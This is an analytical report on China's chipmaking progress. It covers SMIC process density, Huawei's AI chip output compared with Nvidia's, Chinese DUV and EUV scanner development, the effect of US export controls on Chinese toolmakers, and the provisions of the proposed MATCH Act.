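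Further progress will be harder for SMIC. According to heise online, its N+2 process is supposedly a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometer process. SMIC can't copy TSMC's later processes as closely, because they depend more heavily on EUV. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did. They think a later N+5 could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimeter by moving some contacts and power wiring to the back of the wafer, but at a much higher cost than a leading-edge fab would pay for the same density.

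Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first stacked phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors for its footprint and uses 41% less power. Stacking can improve chips, partly because signals travel shorter distances. But the density figure counts the transistors in both layers, and SMIC's process prints each layer no more finely than before.

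Other companies' chips also look denser when counted the same way. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a stacked AMD chip made with TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometer processes would reach 460 million transistors per square millimeter in 2026, and they put Huawei's target for 2031 at 295 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first stacked AI chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

The slowdown at the frontier helps China more, because a company that is a fixed number of years behind is at less of a disadvantage when each new process adds less. TSMC's chip density rose by roughly 60% between its 5-nanometer process and N3P, an improved 3-nanometer version. N2 is only about 15% denser than an earlier 3-nanometer version for typical mixed designs, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC promises at most another 10% from A16, whose main benefits are higher speed and lower power use.

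### The output gap and the growth in AI computing

Demand for AI chips is growing much faster than any of these machines are improving. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

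A chipmaker must produce 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before to keep its share of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, but the new Ascend 950 is less powerful than the 910C. Huawei's share is probably falling, even though its production is growing quickly.

An 8% improvement in scanners accounts for very little of a 150% annual increase. Most of it has to come from other sources, such as more wafers, denser processes, larger packages and better chip designs. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak computing power of the Ascend 950, although TSMC's leading process is only about twice as dense as SMIC's. The B300 also has larger dies, a different design and a bigger power budget.

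Because memory is Huawei's tightest constraint, Epoch AI compares what Nvidia can produce with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

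The lead in total computing power is the product of the other two leads. It halves because Chinese memory production grows quickly, even though Nvidia's chips pull further ahead. By 2028, weaker chips will account for almost as much of the gap as the memory shortage.

The gap between what Huawei and Nvidia sell could widen even as the gap in what China can make by itself narrows. All of Huawei's chips, including those with foreign or slower memory, should together provide just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM once its foreign stockpile ran out, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

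In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations also forecast a widening gap. Even assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it found that Huawei's computing output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. China could narrow the gap somewhat in the longer run. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12% to 18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028.

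Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak computing power per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, but that figure appears to compare Nvidia's 2027 chip with Huawei's Ascend 950. In September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to Ma. If the 960 arrives on time with twice the 950's computing power, as Huawei plans, the lead would be about nine times.

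### Clusters and the cost of computing

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current system links 72 chips in a rack, while Huawei's links 384 across 16 racks, and Huawei plans one with 8,192. 486 of Huawei's Ascend 950s have the same theoretical peak computing power as 72 of Nvidia's B300s.

A large cluster lets a Chinese company run a job that a few weak chips couldn't handle, but it doesn't narrow the output gap, because Huawei still has to make the additional chips. It also raises networking and electricity costs, and the chips may wait longer for data from distant parts of the system. Software is another problem. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

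Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much peak computing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming they sell for $40,000 and $20,000 respectively. The two are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some tasks, such as generating text. Nvidia's profit margins are high, so the gap in computing power per dollar is probably wider when measured by manufacturing cost instead of price.

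The gap looks smaller for whole data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or about $79,000 per H100. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. On these figures, Huawei pays about 1.6 times as much for the same computing power. But its site uses older Ascend chips, many with logic made by TSMC, so computing with SMIC's chips may cost more than this comparison suggests.

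Nvidia's prices per unit of computing have also been falling. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the chips' 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled about every five years. Those rates imply that performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. Huawei has to match that rate just to keep the cost gap from growing, and SMIC's next process would contribute only about 20% more transistors in the same area.

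## Can China build its own machines, and have the controls sped it up?

Chinese companies make etchers, deposition machines and polishers that Chinese fabs use every day. But no fab is yet publicly known to use a Chinese-made scanner to produce advanced chips in volume. Chinese-made machines accounted for 21% of China's spending on wafer-processing equipment in 2025, up from 16% in 2024, according to *China Semicap*, an annual study from the research firm Bernstein (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026).

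### Progress by machine type

A company can announce a machine years before a fab tests it, and a fab can test it for years before using it to make chips for sale. The table gives Bernstein's market shares and the furthest stage that public evidence supports.

| Machine | Leading Chinese makers | Chinese share of the home market, 2025 | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | AMEC, Naura | 31% | Volume production |
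| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | 27% | Volume production |
| Ion implantation and other doping | Naura and others | 13% | Commercial sales |
| Inspection and measurement | Several smaller companies | 10% | Commercial sales |
| Resist coating and developing | Kingsemi | Low single digits | Commercial sales |
| DUV scanners | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | Low single digits | Older types on sale; immersion in fab tests |
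| EUV scanners | A state-run project | None | Prototype |

Naura, in Beijing, and AMEC, in Shanghai, make nearly all Chinese-built dry etchers, and each has about 15% of the home market. Naura also makes 65% of Chinese-built deposition equipment, or about 18% of all the deposition equipment Chinese fabs buy. AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

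Chinese toolmakers are weaker in the most demanding versions of these machines. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that in 2024 they had 10% of the world market for machines that knock atoms off a block of metal, but less than 1% for atomic layer deposition machines, which are needed to make the newest transistors.

Published figures for the overall share of China's chipmaking equipment that is made domestically vary a lot. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% for 2030. *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports the Chinese industry association's figure of 35% for 2025.

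The two figures probably measure different things. The Chinese analysis firm Jiwei says Chinese-made machines account for 23% of a year's spending on new machines and 35% of the machines installed in fabs, according to *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). Cheap machines raise the second share more than the first. If both figures described the same set of machines, the average Chinese one would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

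That doesn't fully explain the gap in lithography, where the association's figure is 18% and Bernstein's is a few percent. The association may be counting older scanners and those used in packaging.

### Immersion scanners

SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has been trying to build DUV scanners since 2002. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* traces its record. In the early 2010s SMEE sold about $50 million worth of a scanner that used 248-nanometer light, then dropped it for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype scanner for making 90-nanometer chips, but it has sold hardly any of these scanners since. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had a machine for making 28-nanometer chips, but the post soon disappeared.

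CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls for caution about such announcements because local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's money and attention, which good news helps them win.

The evidence is better for the newest immersion scanners, because several news organizations have described deliveries and tests. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei, developed a 28-nanometer machine that SMIC was testing by September 2025. Aishengna, a state-owned company at the same address, has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters reported on July 28, 2026, that Aishengna had begun mass production (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The Information, a technology news site, reported that about five scanners were planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the customers.

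"Mass production" here means that Aishengna is building scanners in series, not that fabs are using them to make chips for sale. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered its first five scanners and that validation in fabs had begun.

In September the Financial Times gave a higher target of 12 scanners by the end of 2026, which it attributed to Yuliangsheng. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) summarizes the report. SMIC and Huawei were testing the scanner on simpler chips than the AI processors it is meant for, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production.

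Some of these machines also depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. A company could build a few prototypes that way, but probably not 20 scanners a year. Huawei is therefore investing in Chinese makers of lenses and lasers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Lin Qingyuan, the Bernstein study's lead author, describing Huawei's role as "project management."

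Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares Yuliangsheng's machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML designed in 2008 for 32-nanometer chips. Forecasters disagree about how long the remaining work will take, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | DUV scanners made entirely in China | By 2030 |
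| UBS, September 2026 | Immersion scanners in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Chinese immersion scanners in large-scale use for 7-nanometer chips | Mid-2030s |

The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project based its own forecast on ASML's history. It judged that China's best scanner in 2025 was about as advanced as ASML's best was in 2007. ASML launched the NXT:1980Di eight years later, and TSMC started volume production of 7-nanometer chips three years after that. Adding the same intervals to 2025 gives 2033 and 2036 for the equivalent Chinese milestones. A second method, which compares the whole Chinese industry with the foreign one, gives 2032 to 2038.

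A forecast based on one company's history could be wrong in either direction. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked, and they can take apart the ASML scanners they own, but ASML had experienced suppliers and the world's best chipmakers as partners. The mid-2030s seem a reasonable central estimate for 7-nanometer production with Chinese scanners, though a fab could use them for less critical layers several years earlier.

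Even then, output would start low. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five Chinese scanners planned for 2026 with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines will probably also be slower. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* treats 140 wafers an hour as the minimum for high-volume production with an immersion scanner. If the 20 scanners planned for 2027 reached that speed but ran only 60% of the time, together they would expose as many wafers as about five ASML NXT:1980Fi scanners running 95% of the time.

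### Why a capable scanner can still fail to sell

Nikon has sold scanners for more than four decades, and its immersion machines are advanced enough that Japan restricts their export. Yet Nikon had only 1.3% of the immersion market in 2024 and ASML had 98.7%, according to market data cited by AI Futures Project. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share at 90%, which would leave Nikon with at most 10%.

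Any unfamiliar machine takes months to test. With scanners, each brand also distorts the pattern in its own way, so two layers line up less well if different brands print them. A second brand also requires separate spare parts and engineers. Nikon would have to offer a large advantage to make up for all this, and a Chinese newcomer with a slower, less accurate machine would need a larger one.

Chinese fabs used to make the same calculation. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever "dared to activate" a domestic scanner in its fab. SMIC's tests suggest this has changed, because SMIC can't count on buying from ASML or Nikon. Unlike Nikon, Chinese toolmakers therefore have customers with few alternatives. The number of scanners SMIC puts into regular production will be better evidence of progress than the number Aishengna builds.

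### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* described a Chinese EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had completed it early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

The builders used parts from older ASML machines, second-hand parts from ASML's suppliers, and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart components from EUV and DUV machines to learn how to copy them. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

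Either date would be for working chips, not large-scale production. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019. AI Futures Project puts large-scale Chinese EUV production in the late 2030s, with a range of 2037 to 2044. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV scanners within the next decade.

News since then has been modest. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese, but Li (2026) put the source three to five years from mass production in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Jo (2026) was similarly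 cautious in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. As of December 5, 2026, no one appears to have publicly reported a working chip from a Chinese EUV scanner.

### What separates a prototype from a production machine

Optics are the main obstacle, according to Reuters' sources, because the project can't get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. Small defects matter a lot because the light bounces off many mirrors in turn. If there are 11 mirrors and each reflects 70% of the light, about 2% gets through. If each reflects 60%, less than 0.4% gets through, and the scanner needs more than five times as much light to print at the same speed. The mirrors also have to keep the image sharp across the whole exposure field.

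The power of an EUV scanner's light source limits how many wafers it can process an hour. ASML's current sources produce about 600 watts, 40 times as much as Langdao Silex's. If speed fell in proportion to power, ASML's fastest scanner would process about six wafers an hour at Langdao Silex's power, down from 230. RAND's minimum for high-volume EUV production is 90 wafers an hour, which would require about 235 watts by the same calculation, assuming optics as good as ASML's. The source must also keep tin from coating the mirrors, which would reduce the power that reaches the wafer.

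A prototype can print a sharp line without good overlay, which is the alignment between layers, but a production machine has to keep layers aligned at high speed, on thousands of wafers, while it warms up and its parts wear.

Uptime may take the longest to improve, because many faults appear only after months of continuous use. A machine that works two days a week can be useful for research, but in a fab it would hold up every wafer that needed it. Even ASML's EUV scanners were down about a quarter of the time in 2019.

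A working scanner would still need EUV resist, reticles and inspection machines. AI Futures Project reports that Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market even for DUV resists and have barely begun research on EUV resists.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they lacked. Once foreign supply became uncertain, fabs had a reason to risk buying Chinese machines, and the toolmakers gained income and production experience. CSET says this has "almost certainly" increased demand for Chinese machines. Insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* agree that the controls sped up the industry's growth, but complain that dozens of companies now make nearly identical machines.

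The Chinese memory maker YMTC, for example, got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022. It now plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth fab from Chinese companies (Wang 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*), but its most advanced memory still depends on foreign tools (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

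CSIS replies that China was trying to replace foreign machines long before the controls. An official roadmap set targets for equipment in September 2015, more than two years before the United States restricted chip sales to the Chinese telecom company ZTE.

| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of scanners for 90-nanometer chips made in China | Before 2020 | SMEE had sold hardly any |
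| 30% of equipment for 20- to 14-nanometer chips made in China | Before 2025 | Chinese share of all equipment was 16% in 2024 |
| Chinese-made immersion scanners | Before 2025 | Production reported in July 2026 |
| Chinese-made EUV scanners | Before 2030 | Prototype with no working chips reported |

The roadmap shows that Beijing's ambition didn't begin with the controls. It can't show how quickly fabs would have bought Chinese machines without them.

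To assess whether the controls had sped up China's toolmakers, CSIS collected the research spending of the eight largest listed ones from their financial filings, along with market shares and foreign suppliers' sales. Research spending had grown very quickly since 2015, both before and after the controls, but its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had simply caused the boom, growth should have sped up. AMEC's sales, which have grown by an average of more than 35% a year since 2012, also fit CSIS's account.

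CSIS suggests that interest in domestic tools was already near its maximum by 2022, and that the later controls made foreign parts and expertise harder to get. Alternatively, it says, Chinese fabs may have temporarily bought fewer domestic machines while they stockpiled foreign ones. CSIS says it can't tell from its data which explanation is right. The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment businesses, which don't publish such figures, and include some of Naura's research on batteries and solar cells.

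Growth before and after 2022 is also hard to compare because fear of controls began earlier. YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time, when no significant US controls applied to the company. If the threat of controls changed buyers' behavior from 2018, the only unaffected years are 2015 to 2017, when the toolmakers were tiny. Small companies also grow faster in percentage terms. A toolmaker that goes from $10 million in sales to $15 million grows by 50%, while one that goes from $100 million to $140 million grows by only 40% but adds eight times as much in sales.

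CSIS also points out that China made its greatest progress in industries without controls, such as solar cells and electric vehicles. This shows that China can catch up without controls. But it is weak evidence about whether controls speed up its progress, because governments restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, and progress in those would be slower anyway.

Comparing types of chipmaking machine is somewhat more informative. Tokyo Electron can still sell Chinese fabs coaters for immersion scanners, and Chinese companies have only a few percent of that market. In etching and deposition, where American suppliers face many restrictions, they have more than a quarter. Hwatsing, a Chinese maker of polishing machines, also gained. CSET finds that China's share of the world market for polishers rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the United States barred Applied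 Materials from supplying many advanced fabs. These comparisons support the critics but don't prove them right, because polishers are also simpler than most other machines.

China has replaced very few scanners, even though they face some of the tightest restrictions. Controls appear to increase demand for Chinese machines most where Chinese companies can already make usable ones.

Much of the early shift away from American machines also went to other foreign suppliers. Bernstein finds that Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales grew 25% a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with 12% for Applied Materials and 15% for Lam. It concludes that Chinese fabs prioritized replacing American machines over buying Chinese ones.

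The controls probably sped up the purchase of Chinese process tools, but nobody has measured by how much. Lifting them now would be unlikely to reverse this. YMTC acted merely because it feared controls, and it would have reason to fear their return.

### Beijing's pressure on fabs

The Chinese government has also made fabs buy domestic machines. Chipmakers that seek approval for new capacity must show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The government hasn't published the rule. TrendForce (2026) reports that Beijing wants Chinese machines to make up 70% of the equipment for older kinds of chips by 2027.

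The rule is harder to meet than it looks, because China makes so few scanners. If a fab spends a quarter of its equipment budget on scanners and all of them are foreign, it has to spend two-thirds of the rest with Chinese companies to reach 50% overall. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* notes that the authorities grant waivers to advanced fabs. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on fabs that make older chips, which can still buy most foreign machines legally.

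Beijing's rule makes the causes even harder to separate. It helps explain why the Chinese share rose five percentage points in 2025, but Beijing might not have imposed the rule without the controls.

### Do lost sales weaken foreign suppliers?

Toolmakers pay for research out of sales, so losing the Chinese market could slow the improvements that TSMC depends on. So far, their revenue doesn't show this happening. Bernstein's figures for sales in China show strong growth up to 2024 and a mixed year after that.

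| Company | Average yearly growth in China, 2018–2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 32% | Down by a high single-digit percentage |
| KLA | 28% | Down by a high single-digit percentage |
| Tokyo Electron | 25% | −20% |
| Lam Research | 15% | +36% |
| Applied Materials | 12% | −12% |

ASML and KLA have little Chinese competition, so Bernstein attributes their decline partly to customers having stocked up earlier. Lam grew because more of the new demand came from advanced logic fabs, where it is strong, and because most dry etchers aren't banned.

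ASML and Applied Materials have kept raising their research spending. ASML's rose from about €3.3 billion in 2022 to €4.7 billion in 2025, and Applied Materials' rose from about $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion between its 2022 and 2025 financial years. Both might have spent more without the controls, but demand from the rest of the world has more than made up for weaker sales in China. ASML expects its total sales to rise by about €12 billion in 2026, which is more than it sells to China in a year.

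The argument would be stronger if China stopped buying altogether during a slump elsewhere. If ASML lost €9 billion of Chinese sales, replaced none of them and kept spending the same share of its sales on research, its research spending would fall by €1.3 billion, more than a quarter of the 2025 budget. CSIS thinks most of the demand would move to other countries instead, and the chief executives of ASML and KLA have said the same.

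The case that the controls have hurt American factories is clearer than the case that they have hurt American toolmakers. CSIS found that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA's combined sales in China almost equaled US exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2016, but were about three times as large by 2024. The companies had moved production for Chinese customers to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, at first partly because US rules didn't cover machines shipped from there.

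## What would the MATCH Act change?

The MATCH Act is a bill in the US Congress that would stop sales of all immersion scanners to Chinese-owned fabs. It would also cut China's advanced fabs off from nearly all foreign chipmaking equipment, including ordinary machines that Japan and the Netherlands don't restrict. American allies would have several months to adopt the same rules. If they didn't, the US government would have to apply the rules to their companies.

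As of December 9, 2026, the act is not law. Congressional negotiators put a softened version into the annual defense bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8.

### The original bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 2, 2026, with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. The bill would ban exports of certain machines to all of China and exports to certain buyers. Most of its effect depends on the definitions at the end of the bill.

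The countrywide ban would apply to "chokepoint" equipment. A machine or component would qualify if no company in China, Russia, Iran or another "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. US officials would decide which products meet that test and update the list every year.

Baumgartner's bill also put some machines on the list from the start:

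- every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay
- cryogenic etchers, which cool the wafer to cut very deep holes
- machines that deposit cobalt
- machines that etch and fill the vertical wires used in stacked memory
- anything that already needs a license for every buyer in China

By ignoring overlay, the MATCH Act would close the gap that lets ASML sell China the older NXT:1965i without a license. The bill also presumed that the category of equipment that BIS controls less strictly, which includes deep-hole etchers for DRAM, belonged on the list unless officials removed particular items.

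The ban on buyers covers far more equipment. It applies to any item that "is or can be made subject to" US export law, including foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or a chip that American tools probably helped to make. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip.

The buyers covered include any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. Baumgartner's bill also covered every Chinese toolmaker and every facility belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong, even one that makes only simple chips. It extended to companies with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these, so a small chipmaker that helped Naura develop an etcher could have lost access to foreign machines.

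The wording may have gone further than Baumgartner intended. It covered any facility that "ever has been" manufacturing at Huawei's direction, whether or not it was in China. TSMC made chips for Huawei until 2020, so a literal reading could have included some of its fabs in Taiwan.

Both bans exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. New foreign-owned fabs would not be exempt.

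### How Washington would make allies comply

The original bill set out a timetable:

1. As soon as the bill becomes law, US officials begin negotiating with allied governments.
2. After 60 days, they give Congress a list of chokepoint machines and covered facilities.
3. After 150 days, they either certify that all allied supplier countries have matching controls or name the countries that don't.
4. The US government then applies its own controls to exports from the named countries.

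Officials could extend the 150-day period once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls. They could lift the American controls for a country that aligned later, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

The US government could remove the exemption that lets Dutch and Japanese companies ship from their own countries without a US license. The bill also lets it restrict how foreign companies use American components. For example, it could forbid ASML to put lasers from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, in a scanner bound for China, even if the Dutch government rejected any American claim of authority over the scanner itself.

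### How the House committee softened it

Later in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Original bill | House committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Applications to sell restricted items | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
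| Servicing | License required, with a policy of denial | License required |
| Machines named individually | Immersion scanners, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition and stacked-memory tools | None, but immersion scanners remain covered |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under certain US restrictions |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

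If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, allies would have until May 30, 2027, under the original version and until August 28 under the committee's version. With the extension, the committee's deadline would be October 27.

Officials have a little room to approve an unusual case under a presumption of denial, but almost none under a policy of denial. The change for servicing is larger. The committee's version would require a license to repair a scanner, update its software or train its operators, but would not require officials to deny it. However, one of its reporting clauses makes this less clear by requiring officials to certify that they and their allied counterparts review service applications under "the same standard," just after a clause about sales with a presumption of denial. A strict administration could use that wording to justify refusing most service licenses too.

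Cryogenic etchers could still return to the list, because the annual review can add any machine that passes the chokepoint test. The committee also told officials to consider components such as DUV light sources, optics and radio-frequency power generators. Controls on these components could hurt Chinese toolmakers as well as fabs, because etchers use radio-frequency generators to create plasma.

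Dropping Hua Hong by name would let its fabs for older chips escape the ban on buyers, but any Hua Hong fab that uses SMIC's N+3 process would still count as an advanced facility. SMIC is reportedly licensing that process to Hua Hong.

In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a similar text to the House defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would direct officials to consult allies on the lists and would let those officials submit their certifications to Congress confidentially. Secrecy might help a government that is willing to align but doesn't want to be seen giving in to Washington. The amendment would also make the extension easier to grant, since the commerce secretary would no longer need formal agreement from three other departments.

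### What is in the defense bill

Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so adding the MATCH Act to it greatly improved the act's chances. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include the act in their version of the defense bill, along with two bills on AI chips. The technology industry opposed all three, and the Trump administration had not yet taken a public position. By late August, Semafor was reporting White House opposition.

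Early on December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until the following year. Later that day, negotiators released the text of a defense bill that included the Act, and Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting, said the House Rules Committee would consider the bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers.

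Press accounts give only an outline of the final terms. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the original, but that the bill would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools China can now buy. Techkoll, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the text also presses allies to stop servicing equipment in Chinese fabs. These accounts don't give the deadline, the extension or the standard for service licenses. The House committee's version is therefore the best detailed guide to what Congress might pass, but the final text may differ from it on any of these points.

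### Three Chinese buyers

Suppose three Chinese fabs each want an ASML NXT:1980i scanner from the Netherlands and an ordinary Tokyo Electron etcher from Japan. Two are SMIC fabs, one making 7-nanometer chips and the other 28-nanometer chips. The third makes 28-nanometer chips for a company that is not on the Entity List and has no links to SMIC. The table assumes that either the allies adopt the controls or Washington imposes them.

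| Buyer and machine | Rules on December 9, 2026 | Original bill | House committee's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC advanced fab, scanner | Needs a Dutch license, likely to be refused | Barred | Barred |
| SMIC advanced fab, etcher | No license | Barred | Barred |
| SMIC older fab, scanner | Needs a Dutch license, which it may get | Barred | Barred |
| SMIC older fab, etcher | No license | Barred | Depends on the meaning of "restricted" |
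| Unlisted older fab, scanner | Needs a Dutch license, which it may get | Barred | Barred |
| Unlisted older fab, etcher | No license | No license | No license |

"Barred" in the last column includes a presumption of denial, so a rare exception is possible.

The advanced fab would lose the most, because either version of the act would stop it from buying general-purpose Japanese machines and dry ASML scanners. The fab couldn't avoid the ban by choosing a less capable machine, because the ban on buyers has no technical threshold.

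The bill's effect on SMIC's older fab depends largely on an ambiguous phrase. The House committee's version covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities "restricted by end-user or end-use U.S. controls" on January 1, 2026. If "restricted" describes the company, the bill might cover all of SMIC's fabs because SMIC is on the Entity List. If it describes the individual fab, a fab that BIS hadn't restricted could keep buying ordinary foreign machines, and SMIC could still use it to free other fabs for advanced chips.

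The unlisted fab could no longer buy an immersion scanner, even if it never intended to make an advanced chip. It could still buy dry scanners, but printing the finest layers of a 28-nanometer chip is harder with them. It would also need a license to have its existing immersion scanners serviced.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters argue that China can't yet replace these machines, so withholding them will limit its production of AI chips for years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee quoted a supporter as saying that without the tools, China "can't make their own chips." In August, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House leaders to keep the bills in the defense package. In their letter, which Semafor published, they called letting adversaries buy such tools "dangerous and shortsighted."

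The claim is too broad for chip production in general, because Chinese fabs already own hundreds of foreign scanners and would keep them. It is much stronger for expanding production. Chinese customers bought roughly 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, and the Chinese-made scanners planned for 2027 might replace only about five of those.

The delay before the ban would weaken it. At the 2024 rate, Chinese fabs would receive about 59 more immersion scanners during the 240-day delay in the House committee's version, compared with 37 during the 150 days in the original bill. A full extension would bring the total to about 74. The Dutch government could refuse licenses for some of these, and ASML may not have enough scanners to sell. But Chinese fabs would have even more reason to stockpile than they had before earlier rules. The bill would require officials who want an extension to explain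 to Congress how they are preventing stockpiling.

A ban on scanner sales would also do little to reduce Huawei's output of AI chips in the short run, because memory probably limits that output more than SMIC's logic capacity does. Keeping foreign machines out of CXMT's advanced memory fabs could therefore matter more for AI than the scanner ban, at least at first.

### What American toolmakers would gain and lose

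The act would remove much of the disadvantage that American toolmakers say they face against foreign rivals in China. For example, Tokyo Electron could no longer sell an advanced SMIC fab the kind of etcher that Lam is barred from selling there.

Sales from 2024 suggest that foreign companies would bear most of the cost. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the three American companies made 16% of the five largest toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies, ASML made about 60%, and Tokyo Electron made the rest. The committee's list of restricted companies differs from the act's, so these shares are only a rough guide.

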